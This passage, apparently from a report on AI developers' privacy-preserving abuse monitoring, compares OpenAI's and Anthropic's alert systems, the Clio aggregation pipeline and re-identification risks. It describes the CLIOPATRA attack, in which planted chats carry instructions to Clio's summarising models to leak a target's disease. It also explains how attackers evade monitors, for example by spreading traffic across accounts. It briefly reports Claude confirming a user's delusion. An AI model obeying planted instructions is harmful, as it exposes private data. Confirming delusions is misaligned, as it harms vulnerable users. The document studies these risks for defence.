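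It is unclear who could decrypt these logs. Enterprise Key Management covers application state, but OpenAI's documentation does not list abuse-monitoring logs as covered. OpenAI would also find it hard to carry out a legally required review if it could not decrypt the logs. Private Retention therefore may not match the August preview, in which OpenAI's staff had no copy of the keys. Customers would need to check the contract and the white paper's appendix on the setting.

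OpenAI sets a stricter condition for Safety Retention, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks. Investigators get the text of flagged requests, which PSP never provides. Retention of unflagged content stays the same, so they get no extra record of the innocent-looking requests around the flagged ones. Safety Retention would therefore add nothing if a customer's misuse consisted entirely of unflagged requests.

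Either setting can also disrupt a customer's work. Both cover only three endpoints, whereas ZDR also covers audio transcription, image generation and the endpoint that converts text into numerical form for searching. OpenAI's documentation lists both settings as accepted for customers who keep their data in Europe, but for Canada, Japan and several other places it lists only ZDR and Modified Abuse Monitoring. A Canadian hospital that lost ZDR for a model would have to ask whether it could still keep that model's data in Canada.

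| | OpenAI: ZDR with PSP | OpenAI: Private Retention | OpenAI: Safety Retention | Anthropic: EFS with all options on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content? | Customer | OpenAI | OpenAI, if a classifier flags it | Customer |
| Who holds the keys? | OpenAI, plus the customer if it chooses | Apparently OpenAI | Apparently OpenAI | Customer |
| Whose software reads it? | OpenAI's | OpenAI's | OpenAI's | Anthropic's |
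| Which people can review a flag? | Customer's staff | OpenAI's staff, only if the law requires it | OpenAI's staff | Customer's staff |
| Who can act against an account? | OpenAI and the customer | OpenAI and the customer | OpenAI and the customer | The customer; Anthropic too, though perhaps not because of these flags |
| Can the software compare different customers' records? | Not stated | Not stated, but OpenAI holds the records | Not stated, but OpenAI holds the flagged records | Not stated |

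### Sorting true alerts from false ones

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 customer accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers. Its alarm catches 78% of attackers and wrongly picks out 0.1% of everyone else, which is about as good as the flag-counting alarm described earlier. The numbers are invented, but the problem they illustrate is a general one:

- True alerts: 100 × 0.78 = 78
- False alerts: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

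The developer gets roughly 1,100 alerts, and only one in 14 concerns an attacker. Suspending every account with an alert would stop most of the attackers but would also cut off about 1,000 innocent customers, including some hospitals.

The severity rating helps, though not enough to settle individual cases. If the software rated 60% of the true alerts as severe and only 10% of the false ones, the severe group would contain 47 true alerts and 100 false ones. If the developer suspended every account in that group, about a third of the suspended accounts would belong to attackers. The 31 attackers whose alerts were not rated severe, and the 22 whom the software missed, could continue.

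A person with access to the conversations could do much better, and that person doesn't always have to work for the developer. For example, an employee of a security company might ask a model to help break into a bank's network. The developer could read the whole conversation and still not know whether the bank had hired the company to test its defences, but the company could find the signed contract in a few minutes. Customers also know when their employees are on holiday, which can help them notice when someone else is using an employee's account.

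Customers lack practice in reviewing alerts. If the million accounts belonged to 10,000 companies with 100 accounts each, about nine companies in ten would receive no alert in the period. Most of the others would receive one, and it would probably be false. A reviewer at the developer who handled all 1,100 alerts would soon learn what the real ones look like. A hospital's security officer who sees one alert a year has little to compare it with, and a couple of false alarms might make the officer careless about the next one.

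The developer could learn from customers who reported what they found. OpenAI lets customers share information for an appeal or to support an investigation into verified abuse, which it describes as optional. Customers who want a suspended account reopened have a strong reason to respond. A customer who dismisses an employee after a correct alert has much less reason to, so the feedback would tend to overrepresent false alarms. If the developer adjusted its software to fit this feedback, it might make the alarm less sensitive than it should be.

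#### An attacker spread across several customers

The large number of false alerts also makes it harder to detect an attacker who uses several customers' accounts. If a thief steals keys from four companies and sends a quarter of the requests through each, no single company holds enough of the traffic to recognise the campaign.

Both developers cite activity spread over many accounts as a reason for the new monitoring. But one large company can have thousands of accounts, and neither developer says whether its software also compares records from different companies. The software could do this if it had permission to read all four stores. Each company would then have to accept that a program was examining its confidential records together with those of other companies, possibly including competitors.

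OpenAI could compare the category and severity it receives for each alert instead of the text, but this would be a weak substitute. If the 1,100 alerts fell evenly into ten categories, each would contain about 110, so four companies would often have the same kind of alert by chance. To link them, OpenAI would need something more specific, such as a shared network address or the name of the same target. It may have the address in its own metadata, but the target's name would be in the content, which the customer holds.

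### When the customer's own people are responsible

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. A company whose key has been stolen wants to know immediately and can replace the key itself. Alerts also work well if one employee uses the company's account to prepare a fraud, because the employer can check door records and email, interview the employee and call the police, none of which a developer could easily do. Anthropic found that its customers already monitored their own staff for such risks and wanted help extending that monitoring to AI agents.

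It works less well if the employee runs the monitoring. An administrator who controls the storage, the keys and the alert mailbox could delete the evidence or refuse to unlock it. A customer can reduce this risk by dividing those powers among several people. Large banks do this routinely, but a company with one IT manager can't. OpenAI's index might reveal a missing record, but OpenAI would still have to work out whether the customer destroyed evidence or misconfigured its storage.

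Monitoring is hardest when a company's management approves of the misuse, or when criminals founded the company to get access to the model. Every full alert then goes to people involved in the misuse, who can dismiss it and use the details to learn what the software detected. Both developers limit their systems to customers they consider eligible, which should keep out some sham companies, but eligibility checks do little to predict what an established company will do later.

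OpenAI's arrangement is better suited to this case, because OpenAI gets its own signal and can act without the customer's agreement. It could cut off the account based on a category and a severity. It could also impose Safety Retention and have its staff read whatever the classifiers flag from then on, but it would have to notify the customer in writing first, and a guilty customer could then stop. With EFS, Anthropic can respond only if it learns of the flag.

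Neither system lets the developer warn the people under attack. In the Russian espionage case, Anthropic's investigators needed the company's own records to identify the targets. If those records had been in storage that the spies controlled, a signal reading "cyber, severe" would have been enough to close the account, but it would not have included the targets' names.

### Objections to the two systems

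OpenAI promises that its personnel cannot see the content. Convective warns buyers that this promise covers people and not systems, because automated safety software still processes the content. Customers can check this objection against the wording of the promise more easily than they can check the other objections. The same objection applies to Anthropic. The Stack noted when EFS appeared that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

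Neither company hides this. Automated review is the purpose of both systems, and the model has to process the prompt in any case. The companies argue that people are the greater danger and that the software releases very little. This argument has some merit, because curious employees and intruders using employees' passwords are familiar threats, and a system that keeps staff from reading the text removes much of that danger.

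How well this protects privacy depends on how narrow the signal is. If the software could choose among 20 categories and four levels of severity, it would have 80 possible messages, and each alert would carry just over six bits of information, too little to reconstruct a patient's chart. With thousands of very specific categories, the developer could learn much more, and a later version of the software might send longer messages than the one the customer approved. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, lists software updates among the unsolved problems of such designs, along with appeals, incidents and the question of whom each part of the system has to trust. Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and hardware that can attest to which program it is running could give stronger guarantees than a company's policy.

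Outsiders have had little opportunity to check. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported in August that the technical details were not yet public. OpenAI's documentation now refers customers to a technical white paper and a setup guide. Readers can use these to judge whether the design makes sense, but not to confirm that the software in use follows it. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research says he thinks the architecture is entirely feasible, because security companies have worked with derived signals for decades, but expects verification to be the difficult part.

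#### Undisclosed alert criteria

OpenAI gave no thresholds, sampling rate or full list of categories when it announced PSP. Anthropic named the broad kinds of misuse that EFS looks for, but not how much evidence the software needs before it raises a flag. Without these details, a pharmaceutical company that studies toxins can't estimate how many false alarms it would have to investigate, or how likely it is to lose access. It would want to know both before it builds its research around a model, since its normal work might resemble an attempt to make a weapon.

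The developers have a good reason to keep the alert thresholds secret, since an attacker who knew that the alarm needed eight flags would stop at seven. But they could publish how often alerts turn out to be wrong in each industry without helping attackers much. They could also disclose the full list of possible signals so that customers could judge the privacy risk.

OpenAI responds to the danger of unfair enforcement by saying that customers can see the full alert and appeal. This protects a customer who has done nothing wrong and is willing to show the conversation. But a law firm may not be allowed to show it. The firm would then have to describe the matter in general terms, and OpenAI would have to decide whether to believe a description it could not check.

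#### Moving the investigation to the customer

Gogia's other criticism is that zero retention moves the burden of investigation rather than removing it. In August, Gogia contrasted Anthropic, which wanted enough content to investigate a case, with OpenAI, which wanted the customer to hold the case and the developer to hold the alert. Anthropic later adopted much of OpenAI's position when it announced EFS.

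Under PSP, the customer has to maintain the storage, prevent early deletion, and protect up to 30 days of selected conversations that would not exist under ordinary ZDR. Convective warns that the customer's own access controls and retention policy have to cover these records. The customer's privacy officers may be surprised to find them, because the service was sold as zero data retention. After an alert, the customer also needs someone who understands both the subject and how people misuse AI models.

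The companies reply that customers asked for this, and the banks and technology companies quoted in Anthropic's announcement say the same. But they are a selected group. Anthropic consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. These organisations already have staff investigating suspicious behaviour around the clock. A regional clinic has the same duty of confidentiality but may have nobody to read alerts at weekends. It could hire an outside security company, but that company would then be reading its patients' records.

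## What can be learned from conversations that no person reads?

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are used to find individual accounts that someone should investigate. Developers also use software to analyze stored conversations and report only patterns across large groups of them, such as the share that concern elections. The method with the fullest public description is Clio, which Anthropic introduced in December 2024 and has since renamed Anthropic Insights.

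### One conversation on its way to a statistic

Suppose Marta, who works at a bakery in Tulsa, tells Claude that her manager Greg has been cutting hours from her pay since March. She asks for a message to send him that evening, and after two revisions she thanks Claude and leaves. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how the Clio system processes a conversation like this.

1. Clio takes a random sample of conversations, which happens to include Marta's. If an analyst cares about only one subject, a model can first answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation and remove the rest.
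2. The system collects "facets", which are answers to questions about each conversation. A simple program can count the turns. A small Claude model answers questions that require reading, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions forbid names, places and other proper nouns, and allow two sentences at most. For Marta it might write, "The user asked for help writing a message to a manager about missing pay."
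3. Another model turns that sentence into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, so Marta's ends up near one about an unpaid invoice and far from one about a cake recipe.
4. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k groups, or clusters.
5. Clio discards any cluster that falls below an aggregation threshold, a minimum number of conversations and of separate accounts. If only Marta and two colleagues had written about missing pay, and they formed their own cluster, it would go no further.
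6. A larger Claude model names each remaining cluster. It reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 most similar ones from outside, so that the name captures the difference. Marta's might be "Draft messages to employers about unpaid wages".
7. Claude reads the names and descriptions once more, and Clio removes any cluster whose description could identify a person or a small organisation.
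8. Claude arranges the clusters, often thousands of them, under broader headings. The analyst sees Marta's cluster under something like "Write workplace correspondence", with its size and perhaps its average number of turns.

In the fourth step, k-means looks for the k centres that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ ‖xᵢ − μ₍ᵢ₎‖², summed over all conversations i

Here xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i and μ₍ᵢ₎ is the centre of its cluster. The algorithm assigns every conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until the clusters are nearly stable. If k is too small, Marta's complaint is lost in a large cluster of office letters, and if k is too large, wage complaints split into clusters that fall below the threshold. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because they would help an abuser work out how much coordinated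 activity could go unnoticed.

In the current version, Anthropic tallies the answers to multiple-choice and numerical questions, which don't need clustering. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the process would cost $48.81 for 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices.

To test the privacy protections, a Claude-based auditor looked for private information at each stage of a run on 5,000 conversations. It found some in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. These results are empirical and do not guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents an attack on systems of this kind, and *Urania* (2025) proposes an alternative with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result.

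### How well Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered them without being given the topics, then assigned each cluster to the best-fitting topic. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

This was an easier test than real traffic. Each synthetic conversation started from one topic, whereas real users can move from a tax question to one about divorce in the same conversation. The topics were also broad, so a system could do well even if it confused wage complaints with resignation letters, as long as both counted as career advice.

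On a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlap between the topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which probably also made the test conversations worse. A safety team would still have reason to worry that the sorting was less accurate on the conversations the team cares about most.

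To check the tool, people did read 200 real conversations, and they judged 96% of Claude's summaries of them accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some requests. These summaries usually kept the more harmful requests, which helps in finding misuse but would distort a count of what people ordinarily ask for. Reviewers also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

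Anthropic's first large analysis covered one million conversations from October 2024 on Claude.ai, its consumer chat service. More than 10% were about developing web and mobile applications, more than 7% about teaching and learning, and nearly 6% about business. These figures are now mainly useful as a record of how people used Claude.ai early on.

### The version that can identify accounts

Anthropic runs Clio differently for research and for safety enforcement. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that the research version gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses an individual's behaviour. Results from the enforcement version can be traced to accounts, but only a few authorised employees can see them. This version omits the aggregation thresholds and the final privacy check because these could hide a small group of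 abusers.

If Marta and her two colleagues formed a cluster in a safety run, it would therefore be kept. Nobody would have a reason to open their conversations, but an authorised reviewer could open them if the cluster looked like fraud.

The safety version has found abuse that checks on single conversations would miss. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a network of automated accounts, discovered in late September 2024, that was generating spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. In another case, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to obtain sexual role-play, and in a third, several accounts were reselling access to Claude. Clio compares meanings, so it could group requests whose wording differed too much for a simple text search to match them.

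This is one way to link accounts that an attacker has tried to keep apart. But at least the first two cases involved large clusters. If an attacker sent only 200 requests from four accounts, those requests might not form their own cluster in a sample of a million conversations.

Anthropic also uses Clio when it doesn't know what to look for. In October 2024 it released a model that could operate a computer, and it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which the model did so. Anthropic says the results helped it refine its safeguards and act against some accounts, but it did not publish a list of the unexpected uses, so outsiders can't tell how much the analysis added. It was more specific about the 2024 US elections, reporting that most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaign work that its rules prohibited, such as writing campaign material.

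The most detailed safety results concern the company's own misuse classifiers. A Claude model rated 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and analysts compared the average rating of each cluster with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. The clusters where they disagreed pointed to specific faults:

- The classifiers wrongly flagged people asking for help with their own résumés, programmers asking about network security, and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.
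- They often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation. In a cluster of requests for an extremely violent and sexual novel, they flagged only 60% of the conversations.

When the two models disagree, either could be wrong. Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern rating as correct after comparing it with human ratings of 200 conversations and finding a correlation of 0.84. That is good enough to show engineers where to look. Anthropic said in 2024 that it did not automatically punish accounts on the basis of a cluster, which was sensible given these error rates.

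Research runs can also reveal misuse, in which case Anthropic passes the aggregated results to its Safeguards team. The team learns that a kind of abuse exists, but would need a separate investigation to find out who is responsible.

### Measuring harm to users

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could leave people with false beliefs or lead them to hand over their moral judgements and personal decisions to Claude. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

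The most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations, was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The combined rate of moderate and severe cases across all three kinds of risk reached about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

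With about 1,140 severe cases in the sample, chance would move the 0.076% figure by only around 6% of its value in either direction. The labels are a greater source of doubt. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but "moderate" and "severe" are only one level apart, so a model that regularly confused the two could pass this test and still badly miscount severe cases.

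The cluster descriptions exposed one such mistake. A classifier was supposed to find users who treated Claude as an authority, including some who called it "Master". It also picked out users who made Claude call *them* "Master", and their conversations were the second most common type among the 539 in that part of the analysis.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations containing explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, those rates come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI used automated detection but doesn't say whether employees read any of the conversations.

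OpenAI's 0.07% can't be compared with the 0.076% for Claude because OpenAI counted people, which requires linking each person's messages, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations. OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania was only 0.01% when it counted messages.

OpenAI also used production traffic to estimate that a model update reduced unsatisfactory responses to challenging mental health conversations by 65%. Clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as unsatisfactory is partly a matter of opinion.

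### Measuring what agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) applied similar methods to 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's API. Each tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending an email. Claude judged that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, that 73% had a human involved in some way, and that 0.8% were irreversible.

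These results are moderately reassuring, though the figure for human involvement is probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. Anthropic also couldn't reliably link API requests into one agent's session, so it analysed each action separately. Some of the riskiest clusters involved planting hidden code to steal API keys. Anthropic believes many of these were security tests but couldn't confirm this from the calls themselves.

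Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent, and has measured how long Claude worked there before stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, meaning that one stretch of work in a thousand lasted at least that long. The result is based on elapsed time, so it doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. But elapsed time is an imperfect measure of autonomy, since a faster model can do the same work in less time.

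### False alarms in rare-event estimates

As with alerts about rare attackers, most flags for a rare kind of conversation may be false, which OpenAI acknowledges. A count of flags can then overstate the number of cases, but an analyst who knows the classifier's error rates can correct it. Let π be the true share of cases, r the share of true cases that the classifier finds (its recall), and f the share of other cases that it wrongly flags. The classifier will flag a share q:

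q = πr + (1 − π)f

Solving for the true share gives:

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a classifier flags 0.07% of 800 million users and finds 80% of true cases. The 80% figure is invented, and OpenAI may already have corrected its estimate for classifier errors.

| Share of other users wrongly flagged | True share of users | Number of people | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0875% | 700,000 | 100% |
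| 0.01% | 0.075% | 600,000 | 86% |
| 0.03% | 0.05% | 400,000 | 57% |
| 0.06% | 0.0125% | 100,000 | 14% |

The easiest way to find out which row applies is to read a few hundred flagged conversations and count the genuine cases, but that isn't possible if nobody is allowed to read them.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) shows how reading a small sample of conversations can reveal a classifier's errors. The authors used a classifier to sort conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and one of them labelled about 50 from each country without seeing the classifier's answers. The classifier found 78% of the conversations in which users were mainly expressing themselves, but only 35% of those it flagged were correct. If those rates held throughout the data, the true number would be 0.35 / 0.78, or 45%, of the number flagged. The authors therefore treated their figure as an upper limit.

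As a substitute for reading ordinary conversations, Anthropic tests its methods on conversations that people can read. For one 2025 analysis, it compared Claude's labels with human ones on conversations that users had chosen to share, for instance by submitting feedback. It also had outside researchers in a pilot programme test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. Results also depend on how a question is worded, and Anthropic acknowledges that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Its own teams may revise a question many times over several weeks. Careful wording matters even more when a project uses many questions, as *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) did with 17 facets on 249,834 conversations.

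A sample also gives only a rough estimate of how often very rare events occur. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 conversations from one week and states that about 0.002% involved requests that broke the company's election rules. If the percentage refers to the whole sample, it represents five conversations, which a true rate anywhere between about 0.0006% and 0.005% could plausibly produce. A sample of this size could also miss a problem entirely. A problem that occurred once in 83,000 conversations would have about a 5% chance of being absent from the sample, but at 100 million conversations a day it would occur about 1,200 times daily.

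Large changes are easier to establish than exact rates. In the October sample, 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai were specifically about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports a share above 5% on Election Day. A classifier that overcounted by half on both dates would still have shown a tenfold rise.

### After the chat, and outside the sample

Marta's record ends when she thanks Claude, so Clio can't show whether she sent the message, got her money or lost her job. Sharma and colleagues searched for later remarks in the same conversation. In 0.048% of cases they found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they found signs that users had acted inconsistently with their values. They think these figures are probably lower limits, because someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell Claude. Most users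 who had adopted a distorted belief still held it, so they had no regret to express.

Privacy restrictions also limited the researchers to one conversation at a time. If a user grew more dependent on Claude over six months, they would see only a series of unrelated chats. Studying users rather than single conversations requires other data. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) examined about 2,000 users and found that their wellbeing was more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. This link doesn't show which caused the other.

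Deleting conversations makes it harder to study past trends. Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether the problems were becoming more common, but Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for a limited time. They instead studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, which Anthropic keeps for longer. The problems became more frequent in these conversations, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more open about their troubles, or different people had started giving ratings.

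Some customers are missing from the data altogether. Anthropic's published Clio results from 2024 covered only its Free and Pro consumer plans. Its safety runs included some API traffic but excluded trusted organisations with zero data retention. The 2026 study of agents covered the API but dropped any task that only a few customers performed. If a hospital had zero data retention and its assistant repeatedly suggested the wrong dose of a heart drug, those errors would not appear in any of these percentages, and sampling more of the remaining traffic would not reveal them.

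## What can still leak from redacted or aggregated logs?

Before letting people see usage logs, a developer usually either redacts names and other identifying details or releases only aggregates, such as Clio's descriptions of large groups of conversations. Both can leave enough information to work out which person or organisation a supposedly anonymous record concerns, which is called re-identification.

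### Scientists in published interviews

On December 4, 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI at work. Li (*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, 2026) tried to identify the 125 scientists interviewed, whom the AI had asked to describe a recent research project.

1. A language model read each transcript and picked out those that discussed published work. There were 24.
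2. A second model searched the web for publications that matched each of the 24. It rated its confidence in every candidate and gave reasons for and against.
3. Li repeated the search until it produced no new matches with "very high" confidence, then checked those matches by hand.

Seven transcripts had such a match, and Li confirmed six of them, a quarter of the 24 and about 5% of all the scientists. A matching paper narrows the interviewee down to one of its authors, and some of the matches were theses, which have only one author. In the seventh case, the project was probably still under review, but the search found earlier papers by much the same group. That transcript will be easier to identify once the new paper comes out.

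Each re-identification attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. The models' safeguards did not prevent these attempts, because each step looks like an ordinary literature search. Redaction failed because an unusual method, a niche subject and the order of events can together identify one project even after names are removed. Some of the scientists had admitted doubts about their technical skills or criticised colleagues, and re-identification could link those remarks to them.

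Li notified Anthropic a day after the release and suggested that it take the data down and ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but had done nothing further by January 8, 2026.

*AgentDoxx* (2026) extends the attack to all 1,250 interviews and reports 43 verified matches, or 3.4%. Only Anthropic could be certain whether the matches are correct, because the dataset doesn't include the participants' identities. *AgentDoxx* adds 822 synthetic interviews based on public information about known people, so that researchers can count an attacker's mistakes as well as its successes.

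The rates for ordinary usage logs could be higher or lower. Most people don't describe a research project to a chatbot, but a scientist who asks for help with a manuscript may paste in the title and abstract.

### Contractors and ChatGPT conversations

Redacted text can also expose personal details to a smaller audience, such as paid reviewers. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* on September 14 that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first. But Cox saw internal documents and real prompts, some of which contained sensitive personal details, and OpenAI acknowledged that such details can get through. The project is meant to improve ChatGPT's answers, not to investigate misuse, but a safety team that relied on the same kind of redaction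 would face the same problem.

The software is a model called Privacy Filter, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI has publicly released a version of it and reports that it finds 98% of the personal details in a standard test. If a conversation contained ten such details and the filter had a 98% chance of catching each one independently, it would miss at least one detail in 18% of such conversations. Real errors are likely to be less evenly spread, since OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and that its performance varies between languages and naming conventions.

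Even with a perfect score, the filter could miss identifying details, because it looks for only eight kinds of information: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Marta, the bakery worker who asked Claude for help with a message about missing pay, could be recognisable without any of them. The filter should remove her manager's name, but it could leave in the mentions of the bakery and the dispute over her hours. A stranger would learn little from those details, but her manager would immediately know who had written the message. OpenAI says that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool".

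*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of redaction tools by measuring the risk of re-identification that remained after redaction. Even the best tools were far from perfect, particularly when a name or number appeared in an unusual form or when indirect details identified the person. Tools based on language models balanced privacy and usefulness better but needed more computing power.

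OpenAI's contractors can also see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, which Constantin says sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. This weakens the redaction, because a conversation about a divorce might fit thousands of people, but far fewer if the reader also knows the writer's city and job.

OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked where it told users about human readers, and pointed to a help page only after the article appeared. Two users have since filed a proposed class action accusing the company of misleading them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models if users have switched on the relevant setting, and says it removes account identifiers first.

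### Why a minimum group size is not enough

Publishing only aggregates avoids releasing the text. The usual safeguard, an aggregation threshold like Clio's, hides results about small groups. But if two large groups differ by only a few people, comparing their published results can still reveal information about those few.

Suppose a company's AI assistant reports how many current employees have ever asked it about mental health, and gives no figure below 20. On Friday it reports 31 of 120 employees. Daniel leaves the company that evening, and nobody uses the assistant over the weekend. On Monday it reports 30 of 119. Both figures are well above the threshold, and even a threshold of 30 would have allowed them, but anyone who subtracts one from the other learns that Daniel had asked about mental health.

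Subtraction can also reveal a hidden count within a single release. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration. Even if the system hides the high-frustration category for being too small, readers can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or group.

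Anthropic's published studies are well protected against the two-report attack because each uses a new random sample from a different period, so two studies never differ by exactly one person. Anthropic says it would reconsider its approach if it ran several studies on the same sample or followed users over time.

### Planted conversations

Besides its threshold, Clio uses models to leave out identifying details and check the finished descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* shows how an outsider might defeat all these protections by adding conversations to the data.

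An attacker who wants to know what disease a particular woman has might already know her age, gender and one of her symptoms. The attacker might also know, or guess, that clusters need at least 50 conversations.

1. The attacker sends Claude 49 chats that mention the known details, so that Clio is likely to put them in the same cluster as the woman's own chat.
2. Each chat contains text meant to act as an instruction to Clio's models. It tells the model that summarises each chat to pass the text on unchanged, and tells the model that describes the cluster to include the disease.
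3. If the woman's chat joins the 49, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description. If it doesn't, Clio discards the cluster.
4. The attacker searches the published descriptions for the known details and reads off the disease.

In this attack the threshold helps the attacker, because a published cluster is a sign that the target is in it.

The test used a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's own system. Each run added one of 100 synthetic medical chats and the attacker's planted chats to 1,000 real conversations from the public WildChat collection. With Claude models running the pipeline, the attacker named the right disease for 39% of the targets, compared with 22% for a model that guessed from the known details alone. The 39% includes some guesses. When the attacker answered only if a description gave the disease, it answered for 17% of the targets and was always right. In the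 most vulnerable set-up, which used Alibaba's Qwen models, the attacker got an answer for 65% of the targets, and nearly all of those answers were correct.

The attack worked on fewer targets in larger datasets. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attacker could produce an answer for 26% of the targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The answers stayed reliable, so the attack remained a serious threat to the few people it still worked on.

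These tests also included the target's chat in every run, whereas Anthropic would normally analyse only a sample. If it sampled one conversation in 1,000, the woman's chat would probably be left out, and the attacker would have to plant about 49,000 chats to expect 49 in the sample. Multiplying the one-in-1,000 chance that her chat is sampled by the 2% rate gives a chance of exposure of about one in 50,000. A study of one rare disease would protect her less, because it might include a much larger share of the relevant conversations.

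*CLIOPATRA* ran the automatic privacy check on 163 clusters from which the attacker had extracted a disease, and the check flagged none of them. More than half received the best possible privacy score, because the checking model treated age, gender and common symptoms as too general to identify anyone. A check that rates each description by itself can't account for what an attacker already knows about the person. These results weaken the reassurance from Anthropic's own audit of Clio, which also relied on a Claude model.

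A human reviewer might notice a cluster about one woman's symptoms, so the attack has a disguised version that makes the cluster's description look like a request for a paper on the link between Covid-19 and the disease. With Claude models, the disguised version worked about as often as the undisguised one.

In another test, the attacker recovered secret API keys from 56 of 100 programming chats. This result is less worrying because every one of those chats included a request for the model to keep the key exactly as written. That request probably helped the key survive Clio's first summary.

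*CLIOPATRA* argues that similar systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google are also vulnerable to planted conversations, but it did not test the attack on them. OpenAI's published usage research sorts conversations into fixed categories, so an attacker has no free-text description to manipulate. An attacker could still add fake users to a category until it passed the minimum of 100 users.

### The Imperial College London test

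In August 2026 Anthropic published cluster descriptions from a pilot in which outside researchers studied Claude usage. Before the release, it gave the data to privacy specialists at Imperial College London and asked them to try to identify a user or break its privacy rules in some other way. They had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available if needed.

The Imperial team could not identify any user, but it linked one cluster, with high confidence, to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept phrases peculiar to that software. Anthropic says this revealed nothing about an identifiable person or organisation, but the company plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially and make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive wording. It will also run the team's method on future releases itself.

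This is useful evidence that cheap attacks on the published data fail. At Li's prices, $1,000 would pay for about 2,000 web searches for matching people, so the team could afford to try the obvious approach many times. The comparison with the interviews suggests that short descriptions of many conversations are much safer to publish than redacted transcripts.

The result doesn't apply to Clio's output in general. Anthropic's staff had read every cluster description before the release and removed or redacted some, so the test covered human review as well as the software. The data came only from individual users' accounts, not from companies or API customers, so the test doesn't show whether a cluster description could identify a hospital that used a tool with an unmistakable name. A published dataset also stays public while search models improve and new information about people appears online,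 and a two-week test can't measure the effect of either change.

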